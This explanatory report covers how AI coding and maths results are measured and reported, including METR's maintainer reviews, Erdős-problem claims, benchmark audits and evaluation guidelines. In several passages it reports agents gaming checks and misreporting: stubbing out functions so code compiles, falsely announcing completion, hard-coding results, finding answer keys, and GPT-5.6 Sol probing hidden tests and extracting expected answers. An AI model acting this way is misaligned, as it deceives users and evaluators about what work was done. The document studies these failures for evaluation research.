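Sumner could decide for himself whether to merge the port into the project's main code. On most open-source projects, a contributor submits a patch (a set of changes), and a maintainer accepts it or asks for improvements. METR has studied how often agents' patches would be good enough to merge.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed all the hidden tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged none good enough to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, which is too few to show that test-passing patches are rarely good enough. The 95% exact confidence interval for the acceptance rate of patches that passed runs from 0% to 60%.

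All four patches that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with about 48 minutes for a patch that failed. The patches that passed therefore needed only a little over half as much work, though no patch in either group was complete.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a larger sample and real maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 past problems from open-source Python projects, with automated tests that decide whether a patch counts as correct. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 problems. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and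 accepted only 68% of them.

On average, the agents' patches passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. The maintainers would have merged a patch on about 21% of the problems, or roughly 37.5% of the patches that passed. METR divides these acceptance rates by 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency. The adjusted rates are about 31% of the problems and 55% of the patches that passed, so nearly half of the passing patches would still be rejected.

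The adjustment in effect assumes that every human patch deserved to be accepted and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the estimated share of test-passing patches that are good enough would be (0.37 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or about 47% instead of 55%.

Some rejections were for code quality, such as not following the project's style. Others were more serious, because the patch broke something else or didn't solve the problem. METR also asked maintainers how much progress each patch made towards one they could merge. Even when it counted every test-passing patch with over 80% progress as a success, the agents' adjusted scores were only about half their test scores. Small objections to nearly finished patches therefore don't explain most of the gap between the two scores.

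The stricter standard also shortens the models' 50% time horizons, as METR estimated them from these problems.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
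| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact horizons are uncertain because most of the problems take people a similar length of time, but they are clearly much longer under test scoring than under maintainer review. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but is level with the weakest model when maintainers judge the work, and METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

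METR's data are too limited to support the conclusion of the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* that models had not become better at programming for over a year. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, and the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release. The post also acknowledges that nobody had measured acceptance as carefully for models newer than Sonnet 4.5.

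### Limits of a maintainer's judgement

Maintainers disagree about which patches are good enough. They rejected about a third of the human patches, which shows that their decisions depend partly on who does the review and when. After METR's adjustment, the average gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may be due to higher standards in the project or to a stricter reviewer.

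The reviews also differed from normal ones. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches or guessed which ones came from AI. More importantly, the agents got only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults.

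A maintainer's standard may also be wrong for the user. Large projects with hundreds of contributors need consistent style and thorough documentation, while somebody who wants a script to use once may not care about either. But a maintainer can also approve code with hidden bugs, as Sumner did with the Bun port.

Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark meant to apply maintainers' standards. Cognition, which sells coding agents, had more than 20 maintainers help write 150 tasks, with about 40 hours of work on each. A patch passes only if it meets every requirement a maintainer would consider essential, and a separate score records how well it does overall. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the requirements include keeping existing features working and following the project's conventions. Fixed criteria make the grading more consistent, but they reflect the preferences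 of the maintainers who wrote them.

### When an agent announces that it is done

Users often have neither a test suite nor a maintainer, so they must rely on the agent's report. When Sumner asked the agents in the Bun port to get all the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. An agent could then truthfully report that the code compiled, even though those functions did nothing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Carlini warns that with autonomous agents it is "easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done". Neither Sumner nor Carlini counted how often agents made false claims.

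The rate of false claims depends on what the evaluator divides by. Suppose an agent announces success in 70 of 100 runs and admits failure in the other 30. If only 40 of the 70 are really complete, its 30 false claims are 30% of all runs, 50% of the 60 failed runs and 43% of its success announcements. A user who has just been told that the work is done needs the last figure.

The benchmarks from earlier sections don't give that figure directly. OSWorld 2.0's label for stopping too early also covers runs in which the agent didn't check its work enough, and Thinkingbox's count of records left in the wrong state includes runs in which the agent didn't report success. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* counted a false finish only if the agent had earned most of the credit, so it would leave out an agent that announced success with 20%.

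The second version of the terminal benchmark comes closer, since 92% of the agents' claims to have finished came in runs that never passed. The share of false claims must be at least that high, because runs that eventually passed could also contain them. But agents could continue after a false claim, so they had little reason to check their work first, and a single failed run could add dozens of claims to the count. GPT-6 Astra made about 960 claims in the 40 runs it never passed. At most 40 of its 77 runs, or 52%, ended with a false claim.

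## Erdős problems: full solutions, partial results and rediscovered proofs

A valid proof doesn't always solve an open problem. It may cover only a special case, or it may prove the statement as written when its author meant something harder. It may also repeat a result that another mathematician published decades ago. All of this has happened with claims that AI models solved "Erdős problems".

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems, mostly in number theory and combinatorics, and offered cash prizes for some of them. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website in 2023. In August 2026 the site listed 565 as solved and 652 as open.

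A count of solved Erdős problems gives equal weight to problems that differ enormously in difficulty. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim from 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Other problems had attracted almost no attention, and some of them turned out to be about as hard as an exercise for graduate students.

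### Ten problems "listed as open"

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Weil's wording meant that nobody had solved the problems before, whereas Sellke's described only their status on a website.

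Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread it apologised.

A month later, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reported that Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney had given GPT-5 every problem the site labelled open and told it to search for a solution anyway. It found published solutions to ten problems, though for problem 883 the solution covered only the second of two parts. It also found published partial results on ten others.

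These papers were hard to find. The answer to problem 1043 was a side remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. For problem 750, the published theorem addressed a slightly different question, and GPT-5 supplied the short step needed to get a partial result from it. The ten solutions in Weil's post were all old. The project's only new solution was to problem 848, which one new idea from GPT-5 helped to settle when combined with suggestions from three people on the site.

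GPT-5 can also present an old proof as if it were new. Two researchers asked it about a question in coding theory that they believed was open. After several wrong attempts, it gave them an elegant proof. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked again in a new conversation, the model found Alon's paper.

### Five counts from one project

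A Google DeepMind project shows how much the number of "solved" problems depends on how "solved" is defined. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026) ran an agent named Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Mathematicians then examined the answers that the agent's own checker had accepted.

| What is counted | Problems | Share of 700 |
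|---|---|---|
| Answers the agent's checker accepted as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solutions to all or part of a problem | 5 | 0.7% |
| Apparently new solutions to a whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers addressed a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. The agent had often misread a technical term because nobody had given it the site's definitions. In other cases the site, or Erdős himself, had misstated the problem.

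Of the 13 remaining answers, the agent had found five in the literature. It seems to have worked out another three by itself, but people later discovered that solutions already existed. One of these three was to problem 397, a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematics olympiad. Of the two full solutions that seemed new, the one to problem 652 follows immediately from published results.

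The team spent more time searching the literature and working out what the problems meant than checking the mathematics. During that search, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine was reporting four new solutions and nine old ones, so one more had presumably been reclassified as old. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

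Two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, had a similar experience with problem 333. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that GPT-5.2 had solved it. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper.

### The public record

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a wiki page to track AI contributions. It distinguishes full solutions from partial ones and takes account of earlier literature, human involvement and formal verification. Formal verification means writing the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step.

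Scientific American, citing Tao's page, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding old papers. The totals on Bloom's site can't replace Tao's page because they include problems that people solved without AI. Between the end of October 2025 and August 2026, the number of solved problems on Bloom's site rose by 145, from 420 to 565. The number of open problems fell by only 33 because the list grew by 112 problems over the same period.

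Problem 728, a divisibility problem, shows why the record needs several categories. In January 2026, Barreto and Price got a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI system from the startup Harmonic, to verify it in Lean. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then had ChatGPT write up the result. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) also credits a forum user with the literature search and Tao with further ideas.

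Nobody has found an earlier solution to problem 728, but Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, write that the proof appears to be inspired by Carl Pomerance's work. Tao also observed that the result could be strengthened. "AI solved problem 728" is a fair summary, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the model worked alone and without drawing on earlier work.

### Problem 124: a correct proof of an easier question

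In November 2025 Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124. The problem concerns sets of different whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of different powers of these bases, such as 20 = 4 + 7 + 9.

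The difficulty depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, each base contributes a 1, and the powers in order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Brown's criterion, a known result, applies to any such list that begins with 1. If no term is larger than 1 plus the sum of the terms before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list.

Checking this takes only a few lines. If the next term is *x*, the smaller powers of a base *d* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The total over all the bases is at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. So *x* is always at most one more than the sum of the smaller powers, and the answer is yes.

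If 1 doesn't count, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and the criterion fails at the first term. The bases must then also have no common factor, since even bases, for example, could produce only even sums. The short proof doesn't cover this harder question.

Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, wrote that he believed the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on Bloom's site. In Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Tao explains that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. The two accounts are compatible, because a statement can match the website and still be easier than the intended problem. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a site that collects AI-written solutions, labels such cases "technicality" to distinguish them from "partial" and "incorrect" ones.

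Lean can't detect this kind of mismatch because it only checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement. A person has to decide whether that statement is the right one. In Nguyễn's discussion thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for this check before everyone got excited. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes the same point about ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 with Lean proofs. An accurate claim about problem 124 would be that Aristotle solved the version that allows 1.

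A count of formal proofs can also overstate the number of problems solved when some problems have several parts. In May 2026 a DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that these were formal statements from only seven problems. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. The site also marks a fifth as solved, although the answer depends on what "density" means. The other two remain open because the agent had settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

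### Two of 68, or five

Most announcements cover only successes. Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models tried. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find the ten solutions of August 2026 cost roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 each. That figure covers only problems that the model solved.

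FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026 by the research organisation Epoch AI, fixes the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August, each of which would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. An agent gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. The attempt ends when the agent has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours, whichever comes first. The agent has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

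GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

There is no partial credit, so an agent that finds a correct argument but can't express it in Lean scores zero. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

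The 68 conjectures also come from only 65 problems. Three of the conjectures concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know this number is 5, 6 or 7, and a proof of any one of these values would settle all three conjectures. An agent that repeated this proof in each of the three attempts would score 4.4%, more than Astra did.

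Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. The next table includes the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 other conjectures | 0 of 172 | – |

Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000. The fixed-budget score of two estimates how often a single $300 attempt succeeds on problems like these, and it allows a fair comparison between models. The count of five shows how many of the problems Astra can solve at all, but the number of attempts was uneven, so another model's count would be comparable only if it had the same budgets and number of attempts.

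The score of two is also unlikely to be due to luck, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, for less than $300 each time. Its solutions to the other three problems each cost at least $363.

Whether problem 1 counts toward the score depends on the spending limit. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious one. Astra disproved it during the benchmark run for $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the harness had metered its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. When Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, problem 1 was over the limit and no longer counted. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three. The correction is imperfect because Astra could see the metered spending and might have worked differently with the true figure.

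The cost per solution also depends on the count. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, while all attempts together cost about $44,000 for each of the five problems. (The benchmark run reportedly cost roughly $20,000, which matches a $300 cap, but the failed attempts ran to $545 or more, so the actual cost must have been over $35,000.) Neither average predicts the cost of a particular problem well. Problem 74 never cost more than $271, while 172 attempts on the 56 other conjectures produced nothing.

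By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. It shows how much of the list remains open, but it isn't a score for any model because the solvers had no common budget. Epoch AI therefore lists benchmark runs, its own additional attempts and outside solutions separately. Future models may have the published solutions in their training data, so only the other 51 conjectures would still be a fair test for a model trained after October.

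## What published guidelines ask evaluators to report

Epoch AI chose to list its benchmark runs, extra attempts and outside solutions separately. Other evaluators make different choices, and since 2025 researchers and governments have published voluntary guidelines to make evaluation and reporting more consistent. These guidelines cover scoring methods, settings and uncertainty in some detail, but contain little guidance on partial success.

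### Does a pass mean that the agent did the task?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). Of its 43 items, 10 cover how evaluators set up tasks, 20 cover grading and 13 cover reporting.

The task items test whether an agent can finish a task if, and only if, it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. This condition fails if the task is impossible or has a shortcut. Evaluators should remove anything left over from earlier runs, prevent the agent from accessing the answers, and preferably write a program that solves the task to prove that it is possible.

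The grading items test whether a run passes if, and only if, the agent did the task. When an evaluator searches the agent's reply for the right answer, an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. When an evaluator compares the final state of a database with a correct one, the evaluator should accept every state that a successful agent could leave, and also check records that the agent had no reason to touch. If a language model does the grading, the evaluator should measure how often its grades match people's.

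Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to audit ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had limitations in their reporting. Their best-known example is from τ-bench, the customer-service test. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

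This makes other scores on the airline tasks hard to interpret. An agent that scores 50% could have completed anywhere from 19% (12/62) of the possible tasks, if it passed all the impossible ones by doing nothing, to 81% (50/62), if it failed all the impossible ones. Publishing the do-nothing score beside the agent's would alert readers to the problem, and reporting separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would solve it.

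The audit found other faults that had large effects on scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the test files | 100% possible without doing any task |
| KernelBench | The tests varied the numbers in the data but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (first version) | 13 of 46 browser tasks broke when websites changed | 28 points too low on these tasks for one agent |

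The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark. In one type of attack, the agent has to make a database pause by getting it to run a SLEEP command. The grader checked only whether the command appeared in the database's log, so agents could pass even if the command never ran. This flaw had raised scores by 32.5 points.

Under the reporting items, developers should describe known faults and estimate their effect on scores, because some faults are hard to avoid. They should also publish the tasks and the evaluation software, explain which ability the benchmark measures, report statistical significance, and compare results with suitable baselines. None of the ten benchmarks met all 13 items, and for eight of them, developers did not acknowledge weaknesses in the design or implementation.

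The audit's results are themselves partial scores. Each benchmark gets one point for every applicable item it satisfies, so it loses as many points for failing to specify a tool's version as for letting agents access the answers.

### What the logs contain

Even a sound benchmark can produce misleading results if nobody looks at what the agents did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. One program managed and recorded all the runs, but the agents used several harnesses (which the paper calls scaffolds). Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same harness.

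The team published the logs of every run and used a language model to search some of them for particular behaviours. People checked a sample of the results. Some passes were not genuine. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the answer key online in eight cases. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

Other runs failed at least partly because of the test. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench also instructs agents not to guess, and some models found the right information but didn't answer because they weren't sure it was enough. The logs don't show how many of these runs would have passed without these problems.

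Evaluators can also use the logs to distinguish failures that get the same score. An agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong card. An ordinary partial score might not separate these cases either.

A harness supplied with τ-bench included real test tasks among its worked examples, so agents had seen some of the answers. The evaluators discovered this only after paying for the runs. They excluded the whole set of affected results and explained why.

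### One model, three time horizons

NIST, the US government's standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of cheating in evaluations. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring system. Evaluators who find such runs still have to decide how to count them.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported how much this decision affected its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR published the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, under three rules:

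| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at ten-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in six, fails in four and passes the other ten by cheating. Its success rate is 30% (6/20) if cheating counts as failure, 60% (6/10) if the evaluator discards the ten cheating runs, and 80% (16/20) if those runs count as successes. Ten hours is therefore beyond the agent's 50% horizon under the first rule, but not under the other two.

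Counting cheating runs as failures measures how often the agent does the task properly, but may underestimate its ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that the agent would otherwise have succeeded in them as often as in the rest, which gives too high a figure if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes measures only how often the agent satisfies the grader.

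METR considered none of the three values a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, while the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 71 and 270 hours are therefore extrapolations far beyond the longest task. Transformer also places the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Comparing the 270 hours with those models' usual scores would put Sol far ahead of Opus, but a fair ranking would have to treat cheating the same way for every model.

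METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information.

### Official guidance in 2026

NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide for evaluators, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and applies to both language models and agents. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The public could comment until 31 March.

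Comments and press coverage describe some of the draft's contents. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that the draft covers agents' harnesses, their budgets of tokens, time and money, and the conditions for stopping a run. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST asks for confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through the draft practice by practice. It says the draft treats the number of attempts per task as a scoring setting, and asks evaluators to qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each test item as well as averages. The comment doesn't mention any rule on excluded runs.

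The guidelines ask evaluators only to "consider" publishing results for each task. Publishing them would solve much of the problem with partial scores, because readers could count the tasks that scored 100%.

The Princeton researchers also wanted evaluators to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement rather than reduce them to save money. They had tested 14 models five times on each task and found that accuracy had risen steadily while reliability had improved only marginally. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to use safely than one that fails different tasks each time, even if their average scores are equal.

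NIST's separate publication on uncertainty, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own items from accuracy on similar items in general, which is harder to estimate and so needs a wider interval. If an agent passes the same 83 of 100 tasks every time, its success rate on those tasks is almost certain, but its success rate on similar tasks is much less so. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian government department ISED, gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for the success rate on similar tasks.

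ISED's interval fits tasks that an agent either passes or fails. If 83% were instead an average partial score and every task scored between 73% and 93%, the interval would be only about 81% to 85%, even though no task would be complete. A narrow interval around a partial score doesn't mean the completion rate is known as precisely.

The broadest official document is *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. *Best Practice* asks evaluators to document their metric and how they combined repeated attempts, and to keep full logs because average scores are "insufficient on their own". It doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests.

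### What the guidelines leave out

The next table compares the checklist with the two official documents that set out reporting practices in full.

| What to report | Zhu and colleagues | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Evidence that a pass means success | Metric and method of combining attempts | What the measure is and how it is calculated |
| Completion rate beside a partial score | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
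| Scope | The ability being tested | What the test covers and leaves out | Purpose and context of use |
| Budget | Not specified | Reasoning effort, but no general rule for agents' budgets | Any settings that could affect results |
| Excluded runs | Not specified | Problems found and steps taken, but no count of exclusions | Not specified |
| Uncertainty | Statistical significance | Standard errors or intervals | Confidence intervals |
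| Label on extrapolated figures | Not specified | Not specified | Where results may not generalise |

None of the three requires a completion rate beside a partial score. When OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, it could have followed all of their advice on scoring rules without stating how many tasks the agent finished. The International Network recommends measuring the components of an ability separately, but separate scores for using a browser and a spreadsheet don't show how often an agent completes a job that needs both.

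The International Network's advice on scope comes closest to asking evaluators to state what 100% refers to. If a Pokémon test ended at the first gym, an evaluator who followed this advice would have to say so. A headline or chart could still repeat the score without that information.

The guidelines cover extrapolation in less detail. ISED's advice to explain where results may not generalise would cover METR's 270-hour figure, but it doesn't tell evaluators to label such figures as extrapolated. NIST's practice of qualifying claims could serve the same purpose, depending on how evaluators apply it.

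The lack of a rule on excluded runs matters when samples are small. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra on its hardest simulated network, for example, an infrastructure fault cut short one of only 12 runs, which a reader needs to know. METR's three time horizons show that exclusions can matter even more when they are common and concentrated in the hardest tasks.

### The costs of fuller reporting

Cost can keep evaluators from doing everything the guidelines recommend. The leaderboard's runs averaged about $1.84 each, so running each one five times would have cost about $200,000 instead of $40,000. Kapoor and colleagues didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The International Network suggests starting with a small trial but doesn't say what evaluators with little money should give up first.

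NIST warns that reading every log by hand can be prohibitively slow, while checking only a few may miss rare cheating. It recommends searching the logs with AI tools and encourages evaluators to describe how they reviewed the logs. The International Network adds that people should check a sample of such tools' results, which reduces the time saved.

ISED advises evaluators to withhold details that would help someone carry out an attack, and to keep part of each test private so that developers can't train models on it. It considers a large private part necessary, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators can still describe how they built and checked the private part, and share more with governments or the model's developer than with the public.

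These objections hardly apply to the completion rate. An evaluator who has calculated partial scores can already count the finished tasks, and publishing that count requires no further runs and reveals no test questions. The same is true of the number of runs the evaluator excluded.
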